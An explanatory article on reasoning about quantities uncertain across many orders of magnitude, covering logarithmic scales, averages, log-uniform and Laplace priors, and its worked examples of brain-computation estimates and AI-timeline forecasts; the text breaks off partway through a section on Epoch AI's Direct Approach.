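# Reasoning with a key parameter that is uncertain across many orders of magnitude

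## What it means to be uncertain by orders of magnitude

Some decisions depend on a number that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand, or even a million. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a quantity that might lie anywhere from 10 to 10,000 is uncertain across three orders of magnitude. Uncertainty this wide is common when analysts multiply several poorly known quantities, as in estimates of the number of civilizations in the galaxy, and when they estimate the probability of something that has never happened, such as humanity dying out this century. The usual way of reporting a number, a best guess with a small margin of error, works badly for such quantities, and forecasters and risk analysts have developed other methods.

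Even a wide range gives some information. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of someone who does not know the population of Tanzania. That person knows that the largest countries have around a billion people, and would probably have heard if Tanzania were a microstate like Vatican City. This leaves a range from about ten thousand to a billion, or five orders of magnitude.

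### Logarithmic scales

The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, because 10³ is 1,000, and the logarithm of 0.001 is −3. A logarithmic scale places numbers by their logarithms, so equal distances represent equal ratios, and the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. On an ordinary metre-long ruler running from 0 to 10,000, the number 1 is a tenth of a millimetre from the zero end and the number 100 is one centimetre from it. On a logarithmic ruler running from 1 to 10,000, the number 100 is exactly in the middle.

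Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they suit quantities that vary by factors. *Analyzing lognormal data* (Motulsky, Head and Clarke, 2025), a guide for pharmacologists, uses the example of a value of 10 that some influence either doubles or halves. The value rises by 10 to 20 or falls by 5 to 5. The base-10 logarithms of 5, 10 and 20 are about 0.70, 1 and 1.30, so the two changes are the same size on a log scale.

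The method needs a quantity that is always positive and for which "twice as much" makes sense, such as a weight, a population or an amount of computation. It doesn't work for temperatures in Celsius, because zero degrees is not an absence of temperature and so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Probabilities qualify, but they can't exceed 1. A probability of 10% reaches certainty after one tenfold increase, though it can fall tenfold any number of times without reaching zero.

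Uncertainty about a growth rate compounds over time. If one analyst thinks a quantity grows threefold a year and another thinks it grows thirtyfold, their forecasts for the first year differ by one order of magnitude. Over five years, the first expects the quantity to grow 243-fold and the second about 24 million-fold, a difference of five orders of magnitude.

### Why averages disagree

If a parameter is equally likely to be 1, 100 or 10,000, its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 3,367, and its median, the middle value, is 100. The geometric mean is the average taken on a logarithmic scale. The base-10 logarithms of the three values are 0, 2 and 4, which average 2, so the geometric mean is 10², or 100. Motulsky and colleagues point out that the arithmetic mean of 2 and 8 is 5, which differs from each number by 3, while their geometric mean is 4, which differs from each by a factor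 of 2.

On narrow ranges the choice hardly matters. The gap opens as the range widens:

| Values | Orders of magnitude spanned | Arithmetic mean | Median and geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 100, 200 | 0.6 | 117 | 100 |
| 10, 100, 1,000 | 2 | 370 | 100 |
| 1, 100, 10,000 | 4 | 3,367 | 100 |
| 0.01, 100, 1,000,000 | 8 | 333,367 | 100 |

The median and the geometric mean are equal here only because the values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For 1, 10 and 10,000, the median is 10 but the geometric mean is about 46.

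Each of these averages is valid, but they have different uses. If the three values were possible sizes of a bill in dollars, an insurer covering many such bills would have to collect $3,367 for each, because the large ones make up nearly all of the total. This is the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Someone who wanted to know whether the next bill was more likely to be above or below some amount would use the median. Confusing the two can mislead a reader. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way, with a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. A reader who saw only the mean would expect a crowded galaxy, although the median suggests that an empty one is slightly more likely.

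### Why "plus or minus" fails

Scientists often report a quantity as a mean plus or minus a standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean. For the values 1, 100 and 10,000, this gives 3,367 ± 5,745, a range from −2,378 to 9,112. The lower end is impossible for a quantity that cannot be negative, and the upper end is below the largest of the three values.

*Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* (Limpert and Stahel, 2011) collects published cases of the same fault. In one, researchers described insulin concentrations in rat blood as 296 ± 172. If the concentrations were normally distributed, about 95% of the rats would fall within two standard deviations, between −48 and 640, and 4% would have negative concentrations. Limpert and Stahel recommend replacing "plus or minus" with "times or divided by". The insulin figure becomes 256, times or divided by 1.71,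 and the 95% range (which uses the factor twice) becomes 87 to 753. By the same method, 1, 100 and 10,000 become 100, times or divided by 100, which describes them reasonably well.

The choice of scale can change a conclusion as well as a description. Motulsky and colleagues simulated a drug experiment in which the treatment raised the typical value fourfold. Analyzing the data as differences gave an interval from −175 to 739, which left open whether the treatment had any effect. Analyzing the same data as ratios gave a 2.9-fold rise, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.9. They built the example to make this point, so it is weak evidence of how often the choice matters in practice.

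In the rat and drug examples the spread comes from differences between measurements. In the cases that follow it lies in people's beliefs about a single unknown number. The arithmetic carries over, and so does a warning about averages. In a log-normal distribution, where the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, the two are related by

arithmetic mean = median × exp[(ln *s*)² / 2],

where *s* is the "times or divided by" factor and ln is the natural logarithm. With *s* at 1.7 the mean is 15% above the median. With *s* at 100 it is about 40,000 times the median, far more than in the three-value example, because a log-normal distribution has no upper end and its rare enormous values pull the mean up.

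### Point estimates, credences and updating

A point estimate is a single best-guess value. Analysts who use one often add that it is only a guess, but Sandberg and colleagues object that this caveat doesn't affect the calculation, and that putting a single value into an equation amounts to claiming complete certainty about it. They propose also stating how wide the uncertainty is, and call the number of orders of magnitude it reasonably covers the quantity's "log-uncertainty". A log-uncertainty of 3 means that it would be bold to claim a range narrower than a thousandfold.

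Analysts use credences to say how likely the different parts of a range are. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. It need not be based on a count of how often something happens. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) describes his probabilities as levels of confidence rather than frequencies.

Credences should change with evidence. The prior is the distribution that someone holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the one they hold afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior credence in each value by the probability of the evidence if that value were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that the prior gives a third each to 1, 100 and 10,000, and that a test would come out negative with a probability of 90% if the true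 value were 1, 50% if it were 100, and 10% if it were 10,000. If the test comes out negative, the posterior credences are about 60%, 33% and 7%. The median drops from 100 to 1, but the arithmetic mean only falls from 3,367 to about 700, because almost all of it still comes from the 7% credence in 10,000.

### Wrong inputs and wrong models

A parameter is a number that a model takes as an input. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right value of that input, and model uncertainty means not knowing whether the model is right. Nuclear regulators have had to be precise about the difference because they judge reactors partly by probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which estimate the chance of a serious accident from the chances of many smaller failures. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues,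 2017) sets out the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach.

The failure rate of a type of pump is a parameter. Analysts give it a probability distribution that expresses their degree of belief in each value, and carry that distribution through the calculation. Many of the agency's acceptance limits apply to the mean of the result, so a small credence in a very high failure rate can strongly affect whether a plant passes. The behavior of a reactor coolant pump's seals after they lose cooling is a different sort of problem, because engineers can represent it in several ways and none is clearly the most correct. They usually choose one and check whether the alternatives would change the answer. Drouin and colleagues add completeness uncertainty, which comes from whatever the model leaves out. An analyst may know of the gap, as when a plant has no earthquake analysis, or may never have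 thought of the failure.

They concede that the boundary between parameter and model can blur, since changing a parameter's value sometimes amounts to subtly changing the model's form. Other fields also draw the lines in different places. *Defining uncertainty*, a paper on the use of models in policy advice, notes that the regulatory and management sciences lack a shared terminology. *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Analysis*, which gives guidance to medical modellers, uses "structural uncertainty" for doubts about the model.

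The distinction also matters in AI forecasting. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without any more computers or human researchers. It tries many values for the speed at which algorithms improve. But the model covers only the computing power that runs the automated researchers. As Tadepalli acknowledges, it leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold them back. Finding out how much such a shortage matters would take a different model, because trying more input values in this one cannot show it.

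### Three quantities and the decisions that hang on them

Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He made the estimate for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to forecast when AI might match human abilities and use those forecasts to decide on grants to reduce the risks from AI.

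Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this computation falls about sixfold a year, but according to Tadepalli, estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude. The faster it falls, the sooner developers could train a dangerous model while staying under a legal limit on training computation. Such limits are central to the plan for restraining AI in *The Closing Window* (2026).

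In a survey that titotal discusses, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. A government or charity that ranks threats by such estimates could treat extinction as a negligible risk or as its most urgent one, depending on whose estimate it used.

### Three responses

People respond to such parameters in three broad ways. Suppose a protective measure is worth taking only if some quantity exceeds 1,000, and its candidate values are again 1, 100 and 10,000.

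One response is to put a probability distribution on the parameter. If each value gets a probability of one third, the measure has a one-in-three chance of being worth it, and an analyst can compare its expected costs and benefits. Another is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Here the analyst works out the best decision at each value and finds that it changes somewhere between 100 and 10,000. Whether the true value is 1 or 100 doesn't affect the decision, whatever the probabilities are. The third response is to give no probability and decide on other grounds, such as a fixed safety margin or a general rule of caution. Some people refuse to give a number because they think it would mislead; titotal, for example, considers extinction estimates more likely to confuse than to inform.

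These responses can be combined. Tadepalli gives each input a distribution, runs the model on many random draws, and measures how much of the uncertainty in the result comes from each input. The nuclear guidance allows for all three responses. It uses distributions for parameters and sensitivity tests for disputed models. Drouin and colleagues offer no probability for failures nobody has thought of yet, and the regulator relies on safety margins and several layers of protection against them.

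## Fixing what is being estimated: the computing power of the human brain

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities. They span sixteen orders of magnitude, from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Putting a single distribution over these estimates would be a mistake, because they are for different quantities. Some are for the computation that could do the brain's work, and others are for the computation needed to reproduce the brain's chemistry. An analyst has to pick one of these quantities before asking how uncertain it is.

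### Enough, the minimum and the "equivalent"

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can perform. By a task he means turning certain inputs into certain outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it, or getting a perfect score on the Putnam, a six-hour mathematics competition for undergraduates. The machine doesn't have to be conscious. He assumes that someone already has the right software, which may be very hard to create, and that the computer has enough memory to keep its processors busy.

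Two other questions sound almost the same: how few FLOP/s could do the job, and how many FLOP/s the brain is "equivalent" to. Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Your only example is an old bridge nearby. If it is made of brick, you can count its bricks, and if there are 100,000, you can be confident that 100,000 is enough. You still don't know the minimum, since a cleverer design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do what the steel does. But the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to has no clear answer until you say in what respect.

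The brain is like the steel bridge. Carlsmith lists four things that people might mean by its equivalent in FLOP/s:

- the computation needed for the brain's tasks, done in any way at all
- the computation needed if the machine must also work the way a brain does
- the computation needed if realistic training or engineering must be able to produce the software
- some other analogy with the way people rate computers

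He finds problems with each and drops the notion. His own question is easier to get evidence on, but it is harder to show that a machine needs at least some amount of computation than to show that the amount is enough. One example can show that it is enough, while showing that it is needed requires ruling out every design that uses less.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what they do. A neuron contains a great deal of chemistry, but the chemistry can affect a task only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out much of the rest. The best-studied signals are brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses. The cost of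 modelling them is the product of three inputs:

| Input | Low | High | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLOP for each spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 4 |

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses 170 trillion (1.7 × 10¹⁴), near the low end of that range.

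Firing rates are harder to estimate. Recordings from living brains show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, but electrodes may miss the neurons that rarely fire. Carlsmith relies more on the brain's energy use. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, which raises their results by two or three orders of magnitude compared with Carlsmith's.

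The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes the simplest possible synapse. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can do that with one addition. The high figure of 100 allows for complications, such as the effect of a spike building up and fading over about 20 milliseconds. Sarpeshkar estimated in 2010 that modeling this takes 40 FLOP.

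Computation is also needed to determine from each neuron's inputs whether it fires. Carlsmith estimates this at between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of that range is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, which takes about 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond. Adding two amounts of the same size only doubles the total, a shift of 0.3 orders of magnitude. Including glia, the brain's other cells, which are about as numerous as neurons, also makes little difference. The computation needed for learning is less certain, but Carlsmith thinks various models of it fit within the range too.

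Carlsmith also lists reasons why the range could be wrong. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate one detailed model of a neuron, and scaling up that network's computation to the whole brain could suggest about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Other arguments favor lower numbers. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each of them may be unnecessary. The brain also evolved under tight limits on size and energy, without ever being redesigned from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more persuasive.

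### Other routes to the number

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, at least roughly, and scales up the computing power that job requires. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations per second could match the retina's detection of edges and motion. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so this gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its actual output need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

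For the visual cortex, Carlsmith begins with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into categories using about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People recognize around ten images per second, so the program would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), the shorter account of the work, gives a middle case in which fully human accuracy takes 100 times as much computation, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and the visual cortex devotes 1% of its capacity to this kind of task. That 1% is 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's capacity, which puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other values for the two assumptions give results from 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The results depend on these values, which Carlsmith calls "very made-up".

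A third approach is to find an upper limit. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and with that much power an ideal computer could perform at most about 7×10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s, or 10¹⁹ if it multiplied numbers the way current chips do. This would be a firm limit if the brain worked by ordinary FLOP, but it may not, and in theory a machine can do very long calculations while erasing few bits. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that the computing power required is higher than this, partly because several experts he interviewed were confident that it isn't.

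The last method estimates the brain's computing power from its communication. A computer whose parts exchange data slowly gains little from faster arithmetic, so the rate at which signals move around the brain may indicate how much it computes. AI Impacts treats each spike through a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and engineers measure the rate of such steps in supercomputers. Eight supercomputers performed a fairly steady 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second. At the same ratio, the brain would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100, a chip from 2017, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

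These methods are less independent than they look. The supercomputer comparison and the mechanistic method both start from a count of spikes through synapses, so an error in the firing rate would move both results together. Most of the older estimates that Carlsmith reviews also multiply synapses by firing rates, and he warns that if this basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. The visual cortex estimate is a better check, because its main input is the amount of computation a working program uses. Only fairly extreme assumptions would push it far above 10¹⁷.

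Carlsmith concludes that the minimum computing power a machine would need is more likely than not 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or less, and he puts the probability that it exceeds 10²¹ below 10%. These figures leave open how low the minimum might be. He gives more detailed probabilities only for one specific type of brain model, with a median near 10¹⁵. He is a philosopher by training, and he acknowledges that the way he found experts to interview may have favored those who give low figures.

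### Copying a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, asked what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a copy of it as software. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. The cost depends on how much detail the copy has to include:

| Detail in the emulation | FLOP/s |
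|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and the state of their synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| As above, with ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10²² |
| As above, with the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |

In an informal poll at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to fall between the top and bottom rows. The full list runs from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for averages over groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for every molecule. Each figure is again a product. The one for metabolites multiplies 10¹⁶ compartments by 100 substances per compartment, 1,000 FLOP per substance per time step, and 10,000 time steps per second, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second.

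Seventeen years later the choice among these levels is still open. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They estimate the requirements of two reference models, one with very simple neurons and one with five-compartment neurons that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Even the more complex model leaves out the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories, so an emulation built on it could not learn anything lasting.

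In 2019 Eric Drexler, one of Sandberg's co-authors on the Fermi paradox, compared the computing power AI systems use for tasks such as speech recognition and translation with the share of the brain that similar tasks seem to occupy, without considering the brain's internal workings. The comparisons suggested that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity", a phrase AI Impacts quotes from Drexler. This result and an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a copy that includes metabolites could both be right.

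### How much of the spread is ignorance

The main figures run from 10¹³ to 10²⁵, a spread of twelve orders of magnitude. For performing tasks alone, the spread is four orders of magnitude if one trusts Carlsmith's mechanistic range, or eight if one extends that range up to 10²¹. For emulation alone, the levels that the workshop favored span seven. Specifying the question therefore removes between a third and two thirds of the spread without any new knowledge about the brain.

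Some of the remaining difference between estimates comes from how often a program updates each synapse. Suppose that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses and that updating one takes 10 FLOP. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, once per second on average, needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom assume updates at every time step, and Carlsmith points out that their inputs for spiking neurons seem to give more than the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s they report. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating only in response to events would reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude or more. This helps less for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, whose state changes continuously, and in dense networks, where spikes arrive constantly.

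The rest is ignorance about the brain, mostly about which details matter. A perfect count of synapses would narrow Carlsmith's range by only one order of magnitude. Finding out whether the chemistry inside neurons affects how well people think could change the estimate by far more, but the experiments are very hard. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025, models could reproduce specific behaviors.

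Experts have so little evidence that their estimates depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Carlsmith found that some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start with the full complexity of a living cell and ask for evidence that a simplification is safe. Two neuroscientists who agree on every experimental result can therefore give estimates that differ by several orders of magnitude.

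The uncertainty that comes from mixing different questions can't be separated exactly from the uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Someone who believes that metabolites play an essential part in solving a mathematics problem might give a high answer to both questions. That belief is a claim about the brain that others could dispute, but pooling the answers into one range hides it.

### What the range means for a stock of chips

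In 2024 the AI company xAI assembled Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips that could in theory perform about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Dividing by each estimate gives the number of human-level systems that such a stock could run at once, if the software existed:

| FLOP/s per system | Source of the figure | Systems on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, bottom of the mechanistic range | 10 million |
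| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, top of the mechanistic range | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 100 |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith, under 10% that more is required | 0.1 |
| 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom, ion channels and voltages | 0.01 |
| 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolites | 0.00001 |

Within Carlsmith's mechanistic range alone, the workforce could be as large as a big city's population or as small as a single firm. The estimate also affects who could run a human-level system. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, one H100 could run a hundred of them, so anyone with a chip and a copy of the software would have the equivalent of a small staff. At 10¹⁷, one system would take a hundred chips, which a company could afford but few individuals could. At 10²¹, it would take a million chips. A government that wanted to know who had human-level AI would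 have to watch individual chip buyers at 10¹³, but only a handful of data centers at 10²¹.

These counts hold only if arithmetic is the sole constraint, but Zanichelli and colleagues regard memory and the speed of connections between chips as the main bottlenecks in simulating large brains. The El Capitan supercomputer performs 1.74×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for 174,000 systems at 10¹³ FLOP/s each, but its roughly 5.4 petabytes of fast memory could hold only one to five simulated brains at 1 to 3 petabytes each. These memory requirements apply to emulation, which stores the state of every neuron and synapse. A program that did the same tasks another way might need much less.

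### AI systems as evidence

Carlsmith studied the brain because in 2020 it was the only system that could do most of the tasks on his list. AI systems now routinely solve programming problems that would take a skilled person an hour, and they have proved theorems much harder than anything on the Putnam. Because these systems already run on computers, anyone who knows a system's size can calculate how much computation it uses.

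A language model does roughly two FLOP per weight (a number set during training) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights in use would therefore need about 2×10¹¹ FLOP per token. In an hour, it could produce about 18 million tokens at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 180,000 at 10¹³ FLOP/s. If it needed fewer than 180,000 tokens to solve a programming problem that takes a person an hour, then 10¹³ FLOP/s would be enough for that task, however much computation synapses perform. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate the real figures.

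This kind of evidence counts most against the high estimates. Nobody devotes a million H100s to running a single copy of a model, so no task that AI systems already do as well as people can require 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's highest estimates become less plausible as AI systems match more of the brain's abilities. This evidence doesn't affect estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain, because a program that writes good code need not resemble one.

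The brain is still useful evidence because Carlsmith's question covers every cognitive task, and for any task that people still do better than AI systems, the brain is the only working example. The computation needed to run a system is also a poor guide to the computation needed to train it. ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. To forecast when AI would arrive, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore had to estimate training computation as well, starting from the brain figures.

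## Choosing a distribution: the log-uniform prior and its alternatives

Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. To calculate with it, an analyst has to decide how likely each part of the range is. A uniform prior treats every value as equally likely. It puts 90% of the credence between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷, because that interval covers 90% of the range, and only about 1% below 10¹⁵. An analyst who chose this prior to express no opinion would end up fairly confident that the answer is near the top of the range.

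The log-uniform prior spreads credence evenly over orders of magnitude instead, so each of the four in Carlsmith's range gets 25%. Between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*, its density is

f(x) = 1 / (x ln(b/a)).

The density falls as x rises because each order of magnitude is ten times as wide as the one below it but receives the same credence. The median is √(ab), the geometric mean of the limits, and the mean is (b − a) / ln(b/a). For Carlsmith's range, the median is 10¹⁵ and the mean is about 1.1×10¹⁶. Under the uniform prior, both are about 5×10¹⁶.

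### The argument from units

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the physicist Edwin Jaynes gave a deeper reason for the 1/x shape. If you know nothing about the size of a quantity, it should make no difference to you which unit is used to report it. For example, your probability that the number lies between 1 and 10 should be the same whether it counts operations per second or per hour.

If the prior must be the same whatever unit the parameter is measured in, its density must be proportional to 1/x. Let f be the density in the old unit, and suppose that changing the unit multiplies every number by c (3,600 for a change from hours to seconds). The density in the new unit is then f(y/c)/c, where y is the new number. This must equal f(y) for every positive y and c, and setting y = c gives f(c) = f(1)/c.

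A log-uniform variable also stays log-uniform when it is squared, cubed or replaced by its reciprocal. For example, if the side of a cube has a log-uniform distribution, so does its volume. A uniform prior lacks this property. If the side is uniform between 1 and 10 metres, the median volume is about 166 cubic metres, but if the volume is uniform between 1 and 1,000 cubic metres, the median is about 500.

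However, the argument from units, taken literally, leads to a distribution that cannot exist. There are infinitely many orders of magnitude between zero and infinity, so if they all get the same credence, the total is either zero or infinite instead of 1. The prior needs limits, and these can't come from the argument from units. Setting them at 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, for example, means claiming some knowledge of the scale.

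### The limits do much of the work

Carlsmith thinks 10²¹ has less than a 10% chance of being too low. Raising the upper limit from 10¹⁷ to that level moves the median a hundredfold, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and the mean about 5,000-fold, from 1.1×10¹⁶ to 5.4×10¹⁹. The median estimate of how many human-level systems could run at once on the 100,000 H100 chips of xAI's Colossus would drop from 100,000 to 1,000, with no new evidence about the brain. Lowering the lower limit by four orders of magnitude, from 10¹³ to 10⁹, also moves the median a hundredfold but only halves the mean. An analyst who plans to use the mean should therefore put most effort into choosing the upper limit.

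A limit also permanently rules out everything beyond it, because Bayes' rule can never raise a prior credence of zero. If an analyst sets the upper limit at 10¹⁷ and experiments later point strongly to 10¹⁸, the posterior will concentrate just below 10¹⁷. It is safer to set the limits where values would be close to impossible, or to let the credence tail off gradually.

### When the event has never happened

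The lower limit matters most when the parameter is the rate of something that has never happened. If an event has a yearly rate r, the chance that it doesn't occur in 80 years is about e^(−80r). That chance is 0.03% for a rate of one in ten, 45% for one in a hundred, 92% for one in a thousand, and over 99% for rates below one in 10,000. Eighty years without the event are therefore strong evidence against high rates, but almost no help in choosing between a rate of 10⁻⁵ and one of 10⁻⁹.

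With a log-uniform prior, the posterior mean has a simple approximate form. The factor of 1/r in the prior cancels the r that one averages, and for a small lower limit *a* the result is

posterior mean ≈ 1 / (80 × [ln(1/(80a)) − 0.58]).

If the limits are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹, this gives about 0.0008 a year. Raising the lower limit to 10⁻⁴ gives 0.0029, and lowering it to 10⁻²⁰ gives 0.0003. Every further reduction of the lower limit by an order of magnitude makes the result a little smaller. As the lower limit approaches zero, all the credence shifts toward a rate of zero.

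An older approach gives a much higher figure. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He put a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on the unknown probability. If an event has not occurred in N trials, his rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(N + 2) that it will occur in the next one. For 80 years without the event, this is 1/82, or about 0.012.

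These differences grow when one looks further ahead. The table gives the chance of the event in the coming year and in the coming century, after 80 years without it:

| Prior on the yearly rate | Next year | Next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹ | 0.0008 | 5% |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹ | 0.0029 | 19% |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 (Laplace) | 0.012 | 55% |

A government deciding whether to prepare for the event would consider it a remote possibility based on the top row and more likely than not based on the bottom row.

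### Repairing Laplace's rule

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used Laplace's rule as a starting point for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not succeeded by the end of 2020. If each year counts as a trial, the rule gives about a 20% chance of success by 2036.

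Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and 91% in the first ten years. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year chance falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

His amended rule has four inputs: the year from which to count, the definition of a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast failures reduce the estimate. If the first trial has a probability of 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the probability for the next trial is

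1 / (N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson's central choice for N was 300, with one virtual success. After 64 failures, that gives a probability of 1/364 for the next year and about 4% for the 16 years to 2036. For the event that hasn't happened in 80 years, the same inputs give 1/380, or 0.0026, for the next year and 21% for the next century. This is close to the log-uniform result with a floor of 10⁻⁴. Both methods require the same kind of judgment about how likely the event was before anyone started counting.

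Davidson based that judgment on comparable cases. One was a set of 11 ambitious scientific and technological projects that took a median of 75 years to complete. He favored first-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100, but called each of his arguments for them fairly weak and thought someone could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. After also counting trials by researchers' working years and by computing power, he reached a central estimate of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

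He called these priors "semi-informative" because he chose their inputs using common sense and comparable cases. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, which limits how long such a forecast stays useful. Since 2021, AI systems have learned to write working software and prove hard theorems, but neither can change the framework's forecast. The forecast changes only with how much more time, research labor and computing power have gone into the effort without producing AGI.

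### Non-occurrence at a given amount of computation

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, faced a similar problem in 2023. It used a method called the Direct Approach to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The estimate was a distribution across many orders of magnitude. Part of it lay below 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time, even though no transformative AI had appeared.

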